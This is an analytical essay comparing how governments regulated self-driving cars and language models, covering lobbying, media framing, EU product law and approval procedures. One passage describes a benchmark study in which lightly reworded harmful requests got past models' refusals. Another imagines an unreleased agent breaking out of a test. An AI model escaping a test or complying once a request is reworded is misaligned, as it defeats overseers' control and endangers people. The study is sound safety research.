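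Anthropic asked for changes before it would support the bill. In particular, it did not want the state to penalize developers for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. In August, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, accepted several of these changes, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

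The bill still passed after Wiener rallied AI researchers, actors and some of the companies' own employees, which fits Wilson's idea of an entrepreneur. The decision then moved from 120 legislators to one governor, Newsom, who could weigh the companies' objections by himself. His reasons for the veto overlapped with the opponents' arguments, but he could have reached the same view independently, as several prominent AI scientists had.

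SB 53, the lighter law Newsom signed a year later, met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked him to accept companies' compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of separate state rules. Companies evidently helped weaken California's frontier rules between 2024 and 2025, but did not prevent them.

### Did established companies want the rules?

Some critics attribute the strict talk about language models to the leading AI companies, which they think wanted regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Supporters of open models had said much the same about OpenAI after Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023.

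Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. Altman had told senators that licensing should not burden small companies or open-source developers.

The exemptions make the critics' explanation less plausible for SB 53, whose main burdens fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The explanation is more plausible for licensing, because a startup that grew large enough would need permission that the first companies had never needed. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a year after asking for licensing, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws. If OpenAI had wanted heavy regulation to hurt its competitors, it would probably not have opposed SB 1047, the strictest bill under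 consideration.

Self-driving car companies asked for rules too. Google had done so in Nevada, and by 2026 the industry was again asking Congress for a federal framework. *Hit the Road, Mac* (Farrah, 2026) made that request to the Senate on behalf of the industry's association. Both industries wanted federal law to override state laws. Anthropic was an exception, since Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. By December 2026, Congress had not given either industry the override it wanted.

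The two preemption campaigns had some of the same opponents. According to the Dallas Express, Teamsters president Sean O'Brien urged senators in 2025 to reject the AI moratorium because it would end local control. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety warned in *Advocates Urges You to Oppose the AI Moratorium Language* that the moratorium would undermine state protections against unsafe self-driving cars.

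Resistance from established companies and workers in other industries does not explain the difference either. Self-driving cars worried carmakers and threatened the livelihoods of professional drivers, who had a large union. Language models in 2023 had fewer organized opponents, mainly writers, artists and publishers. If such resistance determined how governments talked about a new technology, we would expect officials to have been more hostile to the cars. Lobbying is a much better explanation for the details of the rules, such as the weight limit in the 2017 House bill and the lack of audits in SB 53.

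### Spending and influence

Federal disclosures show that AI companies' spending on lobbying grew quickly from a small base. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which also lobbies on many other subjects, spent more than $24 million in 2024.

Campaign money was much larger. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants a single, light set of national AI rules, started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In January 2026 it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta had put $65 million into its own groups by February 2026. Also in February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. Its founders include Brad Carson, the critic of the Great American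 AI Act. These are early figures, and the groups kept raising money during the campaign.

The industry's groups had the larger early budget, but Shakeel Hashim concluded in his analysis of the November elections that they did poorly and the groups favoring safety rules did well. He also found that AI did not seem to decide many races outside some local contests and ballot measures. Democrats won heavily that month for many reasons, so a group that happened to back more of them would have looked effective regardless of how much it spent.

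Spending is a poor measure of influence, even in a calmer year. Companies spend most when they feel threatened, so a large budget can be a sign that they are losing. Lobbyists also spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them, as Uber did with Ducey. Lobbying reports omit much of what works, such as a ride in a driverless car with the governor of Nevada. The spending they do include covers many issues. Google's federal lobbying rose from under $10 million in 2011 to more than $16 million in 2012, but that money went toward all of its lobbying in Washington, including on antitrust and copyright.

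Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side won only slightly more often than the poorer one, partly because wealthy groups tended to be on both sides. Usually policy didn't change, which favors whoever wants to block a bill. Both the AI companies in 2024 and the Teamsters in 2026 had that advantage.

A change in a rule's wording is better evidence of a company's influence if it matches the company's request and an official confirms the connection. Nevada's 2011 regulations meet both conditions because Breslow said that Google's suggestions had made them lighter. So do the August amendments to SB 1047, since Wiener said they were a response to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. OpenAI's paper on the AI Act is weaker evidence because several companies wanted the same thing and no official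 has credited OpenAI with the result.

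## Did news coverage and the companies' own claims make the difference?

Companies also try to influence politicians publicly, through how they describe their products. Journalists repeat some of these descriptions and challenge others, so a news story may contain a company's framing, the reporter's own, or both. If framing explains why governments treated the two technologies differently, coverage should have been mostly hopeful about cars and mostly fearful about language models, and it should have come before the rules.

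### News about self-driving cars

Two German studies cover the years before and after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. For the earlier one, researchers at TU Braunschweig coded 540 newspaper and magazine articles from 2014 to 2017 for the problems they raised, such as safety gaps, and the benefits, such as comfort. They then used cluster analysis to group articles with similar codes. Two groups were favorable, presenting the cars as technical progress or as good for the economy. Another weighed benefits against risks, and the most negative group mainly called for regulation.

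*Public versus individual autonomous mobility and the reference to science* (Schwarz and Faj, 2025) used a similar method on 503 articles from January 2018 to February 2023. Neutral stories about traffic and business made up 37% of these, stories about benefits 34%, and stories about safety and regulation 29%. By tone, 39% were positive, 6% negative and 55% neutral or balanced, though the coders agreed less often about tone than about most other features. Safety stories jumped in March 2018, mainly because of the Tempe crash, and then became less common. Despite the earlier bad news, Germany passed its law allowing level 4 vehicles on public roads in 2021.

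A politician who read only the national press would have seen more bad news than most Germans did. In national outlets, 54% of articles were mainly about safety and regulation, compared with 25% in the regional press, which often covered self-driving buses in nearby towns.

Schwarz and Faj summarize a study that found that the number of articles in the United States peaked in 2018, with bursts of negative coverage. The study's researchers attributed these bursts to several accidents involving self-driving vehicles.

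More recent European coverage was also fairly favourable. *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026) used software to classify 2,921 online articles from 2024 and 2025, and rated 38.2% as positive, 14.4% as negative and 47.3% as neutral. Economic framing accounted for 5.3%, compared with 20% for technical capability and resources and 13.2% for security.

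Companies prompted much of this coverage. The busiest day was October 11, 2024, when 53 articles appeared after Elon Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab, compared with four or five on an average day. Lesteven and Thébert (2022), in *Who cares about AVs?*, found a similar pattern in France, where companies were the main sources and shaped how people discussed the cars. They analyzed about 2,600 press articles and 43,000 tweets from December 2017 to May 2018.

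Another European study, *An acceptance divergence?* (Marques dos Santos, Duboz and colleagues, 2022), found less friendly coverage. It reports that negative sentiment prevailed in the media, while policymakers mostly wrote positively about the cars. The two studies cover different years, so coverage may have become friendlier, or the difference may come from their methods. If the earlier result is right, officials promoted the cars despite negative coverage.

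### News about chatbots

Before ChatGPT, American newspapers treated AI mainly as a business and technology story. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found this pattern in five newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Journalists had been growing more critical of technology in general. ITIF (2017), a Washington think tank, found that coverage in the 1980s was largely favorable but that later articles more often raised harms such as lost jobs and environmental damage. The ITIF study covered articles only up to 2013, when self-driving cars were already in the news, so the trend can't by itself explain a difference between cars and chatbots.

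*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and used software to label what was happening in each sentence that mentioned AI, such as a warning and who gave it. Coverage rose tenfold, and journalists connected AI with danger more often. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages, so the real increase in coverage could have been smaller.

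Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, studied 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023 and found that the tone was mostly neutral to positive. Articles about business were more positive, while those about regulation and security were neutral to negative. But 3,076 of the items, about an eighth, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. These items were probably the companies' own publicity, which would make the overall tone look more favorable.

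These studies found that much of the coverage of both self-driving cars and chatbots was neutral or positive, which doesn't support a simple contrast between hopeful stories about cars and frightening ones about chatbots. AI got far more attention after ChatGPT's release, and more of it concerned danger. Self-driving cars remained a minor subject, at least in Europe, where they appeared in about 9 of every 100,000 articles in 2024 and 2025.

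### The 94% claim

When Google revealed its self-driving cars in October 2010, it said the technology might cut the world's 1.2 million annual road deaths by as much as half. Waymo, General Motors and federal officials later cited a 2015 finding that linked 94% of crashes to human error.

The figure comes from a short NHTSA summary of a survey of 5,470 American crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators reconstructed the events that led to each crash and picked one "critical reason," often the last failure before the crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle in about 2%, and to the road or weather in another 2%. NHTSA warned that the critical reason was not necessarily the cause of the crash and was not a finding of fault.

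Suppose a driver glances at a phone on an unlit road with a high speed limit and hits someone crossing. The survey would record the driver's inattention. Better lighting, a lower limit or automatic braking might also have saved the pedestrian, but the 94% figure doesn't reflect this because the survey assigns each crash only one critical reason.

Officials sometimes stretched the claim further. In her introduction to NHTSA's 2017 guidance, Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, applied the figure to fatal crashes and said that automated driving could address "the root cause." The survey was not limited to fatal crashes, and it left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m.

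In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called on the Transportation Department to stop using the number. She objected that using it relieved everyone else of responsibility for safety, including the people who design roads and vehicles.

The figure is also a poor forecast of what self-driving cars can do, because software makes mistakes too. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reexamined crashes from the same survey. It estimated that cars with perfect vision that never got drunk or fell asleep would prevent only about a third of them. To prevent many of the rest, the cars would have to drive more cautiously than people do, for example by never speeding. Developers say they design their cars to do this, so the share could be well above a third.

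In 2026, an R Street Institute article on driverless cars was still making the safety argument, citing the "overwhelming majority of car crashes" that humans cause. The article also recalls that safety campaigners warned in 2017 that the public would become "crash test dummies," but the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act despite their objections.

### Executives who warned about their own technology

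AI executives promised benefits too, but they also warned of disaster. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could "go quite wrong." He proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them."

Two weeks later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized the statement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and hundreds of researchers also signed it.

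Some critics dismissed the warnings as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. This can't explain why so many academics signed, or why Geoffrey Hinton did, having just left Google so that he could speak freely. But the executives could warn people with little risk to sales because they were mostly talking about future models. Altman also told the senators that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools far outweighed the risks. A car company's warnings about deadly failures would have applied to the car it wanted people to ride in.

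The warnings seem to have changed how some leaders spoke. In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI that promised a "pro-innovation" approach. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, and on June 7 he announced the AI safety summit that took place at Bletchley Park. In September European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

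The warnings had a clearer effect on what leaders said than on what they enacted. Sunak had other reasons to change his emphasis, including an open letter that spring in which researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His government still didn't propose a law on frontier models. EU member governments had agreed to cover general-purpose systems months before the executives' statement.

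### Why Waymo avoided the word "AI"

Self-driving car companies had good reason to stay out of this debate. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI makes self-driving cars possible*, noticed that Waymo's website never mentioned AI, although its cars depend on it. Companies in almost every other industry were advertising their use of AI at the time.

Eran Ofir, who runs the driving-software company Imagry, told Lazzaro that the reason was regulation. He said car developers had spent years winning regulators' trust and did not want the argument over restricting AI to spread to their cars. But Ofir doesn't speak for Waymo, which may have thought that passengers cared more about the ride than about the software.

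In October 2024, two months after Lazzaro's article, Waymo published research on an experimental driving model built on Gemini, Google's language model. Still, its earlier silence on the subject suggests that the label "artificial intelligence" had become a liability. The label had helped make the car sound advanced in 2011, when Google's lobbyist used it to describe the car's technology to Nevada's legislators.

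### Regret over social media

Many politicians said they had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Senator Richard Blumenthal said at Altman's hearing. He wanted Congress to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real." In July 2023, when President Biden announced the companies' voluntary commitments, he said social media had shown "the harm that powerful technology can do without the right safeguards in place." Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, complained of "a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen."

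Self-driving cars may have benefited from arriving while politicians still trusted technology companies, which could explain part of the difference in how governments regulated them and language models. When Nevada passed its self-driving car law in 2011, many people still admired social media for helping protesters organize during the Arab Spring. By 2023, politicians of both parties blamed social media for harming children and spreading lies.

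But if politicians had become warier of all new technology, they should have become warier of self-driving cars too. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, broke on March 17, 2018, the day before the Tempe crash. It gave Congress a strong reminder of what lightly regulated technology might do. Yet most states went on allowing self-driving cars, and by 2025 the federal government was loosening its rules for them. Most politicians seem to have become warier only of technology that resembled social media. Blumenthal was more consistent, since he had also objected to the AV START Act.

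Politicians also disagreed about the lesson. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the moratorium on state AI laws, credited light regulation in the 1990s with the success of America's internet industry. Regret over inaction is a weak explanation for the EU's rules for models, because the EU adopted a major law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, in 2022.

The comparison with social media fits companion chatbots best. Both can harm children who use them alone at home, and New York and California acted quickly on the chatbots. The comparison fits frontier models less well, since the main fears about them are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. By early December 2026, three and a half years after Blumenthal's warning, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

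### Do frightening stories change minds?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of framing directly in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. They randomly assigned some participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others to read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

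The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, they worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Talk of extinction therefore doesn't seem to distract people from other harms, as some critics feared it would, but it also isn't the main reason people worry about AI. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, and people who become more concerned about a risk may not support a law or vote for one.

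In a smaller experiment for a student thesis, Obozintsev compared stories that framed AI as social progress with stories that framed it as a Pandora's box, and found an even smaller effect on people's opinions, close to none. A small experiment can easily miss a modest effect, so this result doesn't show that framing never matters.

Schwarz and Faj cite a study in which people who saw positive headlines about driverless cars were more willing to ride in one than people who saw negative headlines. Jessica Myrick, who led an experiment with more than 700 people on how companies promote the cars, told Penn State that opinions are much harder to change once people have formed them. If she is right, Google gained a lasting advantage by describing its cars as lifesavers before most people had heard of them. But surveys found that most Americans still feared the cars.

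Framing may also influence lawmakers directly, whatever the public thinks. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Emails that told a story drew at least as much interest as emails that offered expert information. The researchers measured interest by what legislators did with the emails, such as clicking on links, which is weak evidence of how they would vote.

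### Did coverage come before the laws?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act well before the surge in news coverage, and member governments extended it to general-purpose systems within a week of ChatGPT's release. The surge came early enough to have influenced both the European Parliament's stricter version of June 2023 and Biden's executive order that October.

Even there, coverage may not have been the cause. Legislators could try ChatGPT for themselves, so the product could have both alarmed them and excited journalists. Politicians also create news. A Senate hearing on the dangers of AI produces a week of stories on the subject. Ryazanov and colleagues found that political leaders became more prominent in stories about AI after ChatGPT, and Xian and colleagues found that jumps in coverage coincided with policy discussions as well as with new technology. Because the numbers of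 stories and bills rose together, it's hard to tell which led to the other.

A better test would track the tone of coverage month by month in several countries and check whether new bills followed changes in tone. It would also need to include places where coverage turned negative and the government did nothing, which a study of only successful laws would miss.

Companies' claims are easier to trace than the effect of news coverage. Google promised fewer road deaths months before its lobbyist made the same argument in Nevada, and well before Alex Padilla made it in California. Legislators repeated the promise, though Padilla might have thought of the argument on his own.

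## Did it matter that cars already had regulators?

The legislators who repeated Google's promise of fewer road deaths already had many laws about cars. States had licensed drivers and registered vehicles since the early twentieth century, and federal safety standards dated from the 1960s. Insurers covered crashes, and courts knew how to divide the blame for them. A state that let self-driving cars onto its roads kept nearly all its existing powers over them.

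Language models had no regulatory system as complete as the one for cars. If existing institutions explain the difference, politicians worried more about language models than about self-driving cars because only the cars already had someone in charge of them. The timing fits, since the institutions are decades older than either technology. But they also came before everything else in both histories, so timing matters less than how they affected the new laws.

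### Why self-driving cars were probably legal already

In 2012 many people believed that self-driving cars were illegal. The claim appeared on Wikipedia and in a New York Times opinion article. Bryant Walker Smith disputed it that year in a study that became the law review article *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014). He started from the principle that "everything is permitted unless prohibited" and looked for a prohibition in a road treaty, the federal vehicle standards and the vehicle codes of all fifty states.

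The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic was one of the bigger obstacles to self-driving cars. It set common rules after thousands of Americans shipped their cars to Europe following the Second World War and met unfamiliar customs on the roads. Under Article 8, every vehicle "shall have a driver," and drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times. The United States ratified the convention in 1950, which gave it the force of a federal statute, so Nevada could not override it.

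In a blog post summarizing his study, *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, Smith answered that the test cars of the time had a person who could start them, stop them and take over. He went further and argued that a car with nobody behind the wheel would probably comply too if it drove at least as safely and lawfully as a person. It would still be under control, he reasoned, whether its legal driver was a human, a computer or a company.

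That second argument is weaker, since the diplomats of 1949 presumably assumed that drivers would be human. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, Smith (2020) still wrote that it was uncertain how the driver requirement applied to automated vehicles. Many European countries follow a similar treaty from 1968, whose members removed the doubt with an amendment that took effect in 2022.

Nevada's first regulations raised the same question. They treated the person who caused the car to engage as its operator, even if that person was not in the car. A post at Stanford CIS (2012), a law school center where Smith worked, asked whether that person had to be human, and whether a motor vehicle department could name anyone as the driver of a car that, by statute, drives itself.

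The federal standards were less of a problem because they mostly describe equipment. Smith found only one possible conflict, a rule about emergency flashers.

State codes didn't forbid automated driving either, but they assumed that a person was driving. New York required drivers to keep one hand on the steering wheel, though it didn't require them to steer with that hand. Washington, D.C., required drivers' full attention. Many codes also require "reasonable" or "prudent" driving, which is hard to apply to software whose designers made the relevant decisions long before the trip. Smith therefore concluded only that the cars were probably legal, and a company planning to invest heavily would want more certainty than that.

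### Permission or restriction?

If Smith was right, the first state laws did more to restrict the cars than to legalize them. Nevada required special registration for both the car and its operator, while neighboring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither. But newspapers reported that Nevada, Florida and California had made the cars legal.

Nevada's 2011 law on self-driving cars and California's SB 53 on AI models both put conditions on something that was probably already legal, but only Nevada's sounded like permission. The older law on cars probably explains the difference. Vehicle codes mention drivers constantly, so people assumed that a car needed one, and a statute about self-driving cars seemed to allow them even if it consisted mostly of conditions. Nobody assumed that a company needed a state's consent to release a program that writes text, so a statute on models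 sounded like a restriction.

The difference was partly real. Car law contained many old requirements, and new laws or rules could remove some of them, as NHTSA proposed in 2026 for windshield wipers and brake pedals. Model developers had few such rules to escape, so Congress could mainly offer them protection from state laws and lawsuits. This helps explain why the federal government was loosening rules for cars while legislators added duties for models.

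### How the EU kept cars out of the AI Act

The effect of existing law is easier to see in Europe, because the same EU institutions wrote rules for both technologies within a few years of each other. The EU AI Act counts AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that an outside body has to check. *Annex I* lists the laws for these products in two groups. Section A covers products such as toys, elevators and medical devices, whose makers must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as the older product rules. Section B covers cars, trains, ships and aircraft.

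Article 2(2) exempts the products in Section B from nearly all of the AI Act. The reason appears in *Recital 49*, which calls for adding AI requirements to the older laws covering these products "without interfering with existing governance." Under the European Commission's *Article 109* (2026), future vehicle rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account, which gives the Commission more freedom than an order to apply them would.

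The European Union's July 2026 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) kept this arrangement and moved machinery into Section B. It also delayed the high-risk requirements for products until August 2028.

| AI system | Older EU safety law? | Does the AI Act apply its main requirements directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a medical device | Yes | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Safety component of industrial machinery | Yes | No, after the 2026 change |
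| Automated driving system | Yes | No |
| General-purpose model | No | Yes, through separate duties for models |

An older law was evidently not enough to keep an industry out of the AI Act, since medical devices had one and were still covered. The Act originally divided industries according to a technical difference between two families of EU product law, but machinery later moved to Section B even though its law stayed in the same family. The European Union cited the nature of the sector and a wish for simpler rules. An industry's place on the list is therefore partly a political choice, though it is hard to imagine general-purpose models moving to Section B, because there is no older law that could regulate them instead.

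The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself. Its AI Office also supervises products that a company builds on its own model, unless they are related to products in Annex I. If Waymo drove in Europe with software based on Google's Gemini, the Commission would apparently supervise Gemini as a model, while a vehicle authority would decide whether to approve the driving system.

### How a driverless vehicle gets approved

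The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the approval procedure. The manufacturer first gives a national approval authority a file describing the driving system's hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can drive, what it does if something fails, and how the manufacturer tested it, including how uncertain the results are. The manufacturer must also declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

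The authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses how the system handles ordinary traffic, emergencies such as a sudden obstacle, and failures of the vehicle or its software. The system must obey local traffic law and respond to police officers, road works and emergency vehicles. It must recognize when it is about to leave the conditions its maker designed it for, and then stop safely. It may not put its passengers' lives ahead of other people's, or choose between people by their personal characteristics.

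If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate, and the manufacturer must keep reporting how the system performs on the road. The procedure covers only vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a parking facility. The certificate doesn't entitle a company to run a taxi service, because each EU country still regulates how the vehicles operate in its traffic.

"Unreasonable risk" means a higher overall risk, to passengers and other road users, than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service and conditions. The regulation leaves the exact threshold to the manufacturer, which must consider crash data and the performance of careful, competent drivers where such information exists. A manufacturer might choose a lenient comparison, but the authority at least knows what to ask about.

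### What models lacked

No American agency was responsible for language models, and the EU had to create one, the AI Office. Language models also aren't confined to a particular place or task. A robotaxi company can say that its cars drive in San Francisco at speeds up to a certain limit, and a regulator can test them there. A chatbot's users may ask it for a bedtime story, a contract or a computer program, in any country where it is available.

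Language models also had no equivalent of the human driver. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) compares general-purpose models with AI systems built for one task, such as screening job applicants. The developer of a screening tool can hold back some past cases with known outcomes and check how often the tool predicts those outcomes correctly. The test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and another evaluator can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and these measurements may be a poor predictor of how well the model does a particular job.

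The harms differ as well. A story for children might be unsuitable for their age, a legal brief might cite invented cases, and a program might contain a security flaw. The features these uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators fall back on those features because they are easy to measure, and that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance." The computation thresholds in the EU's and California's laws fit this description because they identify powerful models but don't show whether any particular use is dangerous.

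Regulators can compare a language model with a baseline for some specific dangers. For example, developers have tested whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack more than an internet search would. But a good result on that test would not show whether the model is biased in hiring or deceives its users. For cars, a count of crashes per mile covers most of what people fear.

### Crash tests and benchmarks

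Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that crash tests work because engineers know how speed, weight and construction affect the result. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometers an hour, engineers expect it to protect them at lower speeds too, so a few tests can stand in for many crashes that nobody staged. Legislators sometimes hope that standard tests will do the same for language models, which the paper treats as a misunderstanding of why crash tests work. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model turns a request into an answer, and a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if the wording changes.

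The researchers checked this with 160 harmful requests from an existing safety benchmark. They wrote each request in 20 versions that differed in details such as capitalization but not in meaning, and gave every version to 11 models, which produced 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the version. For Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20%.

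These were fairly small models, and another AI model graded the answers, so the figures may not apply to the frontier models of 2026. The reasoning about physics doesn't depend on them, but it gives cars less of an advantage than it first appears to. A crash test measures how well a car's body protects people, not whether its software will detect a school bus, and that software is also a neural network. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) describes traditional automotive standards as ill-equipped for such software because engineers developed them for predictable mechanical systems.

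Vehicle regulators have reached a similar conclusion. The global rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 use a safety case and a review of how the manufacturer manages safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Minutes of a March session published by GlobalAutoRegs show that the drafts relied more on these methods and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for models also rely heavily on companies' own risk assessments.

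A regulator who doesn't understand the software can still compare self-driving cars with human drivers by counting injuries over millions of miles. Stanovsky and colleagues put autonomous vehicles among the high-risk uses that need a human in the loop, because tests can't guarantee safety in advance. But Waymo has operated without a driver in the car for years, and its record on the road is better evidence about its safety than any test before launch could be. Someone has to allow the cars on the road before they can build up such a record.

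### City by city, or everywhere at once

Governments could allow those miles in small amounts. Google revealed its self-driving cars in 2010, and Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the global rules came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true. A robotaxi company needs cars, maps and depots in each new city, so officials in the second city can study what went wrong in the first.

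OpenAI released ChatGPT on a website on November 30, 2022. By one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million monthly users about two months later. People in most of the world could use the same model before any government had examined it, so no city or state could try it cautiously first. A governor who invited a few dozen test cars in 2015 risked much less than one deciding how to handle a product that millions of residents already used.

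Regulators also slowed the spread of the cars. The EU capped registrations of driverless vehicles. When it lifted the cap for cars that park themselves, the European Commission required them to stay below about 20 miles an hour (30 kilometers an hour) and to avoid hitting anything in their path. The Commission could start with the easiest place and the lowest speed, but regulators hardly have that option with a chatbot.

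The contrast has exceptions. A faulty software update can reach every car in a fleet on the same day, and a developer can release a model gradually, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Italy also got OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in the country. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, rapid release is therefore partly a business decision that a law could change.

### Was existing law enough for AI?

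Language models did have some regulators. In April 2023 the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Three other federal agencies joined the commission in promising to enforce laws against discrimination and unfair practices. Regulators had applied such laws to automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing years before ChatGPT. Italy used an existing privacy law to act against OpenAI. Smith also said in 2023 that existing law was still relevant to generative AI.

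*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) finds strong agreement that generative AI needs regulation, but strong disagreement over whether to extend existing laws or write new ones. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) describes a similar split among countries. The EU, Canada, Brazil and South Korea favored one law for AI in general, and the United States, Britain, Israel and Switzerland favored separate rules for each use.

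Park prefers separate rules because AI systems pose such different dangers. A system that drives should be safe, one that allocates loans should be fair and explain its decisions, and one that generates text should not help people misuse it. A single list of requirements would burden some systems with rules unrelated to their risks. Wang and colleagues also want legislators to regulate uses and effects. Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is a New Mexico bill that covered generative AI but required companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind its outputs. That requirement makes sense for a credit score, but much less for a chatbot trained on an enormous amount of text.

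Rules for each use still leave gaps. If a thief copies a model's weights, or an unreleased agent breaks out of a test, there is no hiring decision or loan for the usual regulator to examine. Existing laws also tend to apply to the company that uses a model, which may know little about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British rules for online content, personal data and finance, as well as the EU's AI Act, and concludes that other companies in the supply chain hold much of the necessary knowledge and control. A financial regulator can question a bank about its AI adviser, but the bank may be unable to explain a model it rents.

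Existing law therefore dealt with ordinary harms better than with the disasters that frontier laws address. Some politicians were wrong to say that AI was unregulated, but those who warned about cyberattacks and loss of control were right that no agency was clearly responsible for preventing them.

### What the car regulators could do

After a century of car regulation, regulators had legal powers but often little knowledge of software. Nevada's motor vehicle department relied on a Google lawyer when it wrote its first rules. Ullrich and colleagues found that automotive safety standards were behind general AI standards in recognizing how much a system depends on its data and in covering its whole life cycle.

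The regulators' existing powers still mattered. California's DMV could order Waymo off the freeways because its cars had trouble with construction zones, even without knowing what was wrong with the software. The federal government had no similar procedure when Mythos alarmed it.

A more serious objection is that existing law left governments room to choose. In Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith says that a state that supports automated driving may well conclude that its laws already allow it, while a resistant state will probably conclude the opposite. If so, the law shaped officials' attitudes, but their attitudes also shaped how they read the law. American states have similar vehicle codes and the same federal standards, so these can't explain why Arizona welcomed driverless cars years before its neighbors did.

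### Countries that treated the two alike

China fits the institutional explanation well. Chatbots there came under the Cyberspace Administration, which already policed online content and had required companies to register recommendation algorithms since 2022. So self-driving cars and chatbots both faced a powerful existing regulator, and both needed official approval. But the Chinese government requires approval for many things, so it might have treated the two alike even without those regulators.

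South Korea is harder to explain because it wrote similar kinds of laws for self-driving cars and language models, even though, much like the United States, it had long regulated cars and had no dedicated regulator for models. A law in force since 2020 lets the government set up pilot zones for self-driving cars, and a general AI law took effect in January 2026. Both combine support for the industry with safety duties. The lack of a regulator isn't enough to alarm a government, since Japan also lacked one for models and still presented them mainly as an opportunity.

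Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, although Britain already had more law on cars than on language models. A year earlier, a government white paper had left AI to existing regulators. British traffic law depended so heavily on a human driver that Parliament had to decide who would be responsible for a car without one. Ministers could postpone a law on language models because no existing statute prevented their use.

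## What do these explanations predict for AI agents?

An AI agent acts in the world, as a self-driving car does, and can spend a customer's money or damage another company's computers. But it is distributed as software, so millions of people can start using it within weeks. A government could require a permit before launch, as California does for driverless taxis, or wait until people are using the product to decide what to do, as most governments did with chatbots.

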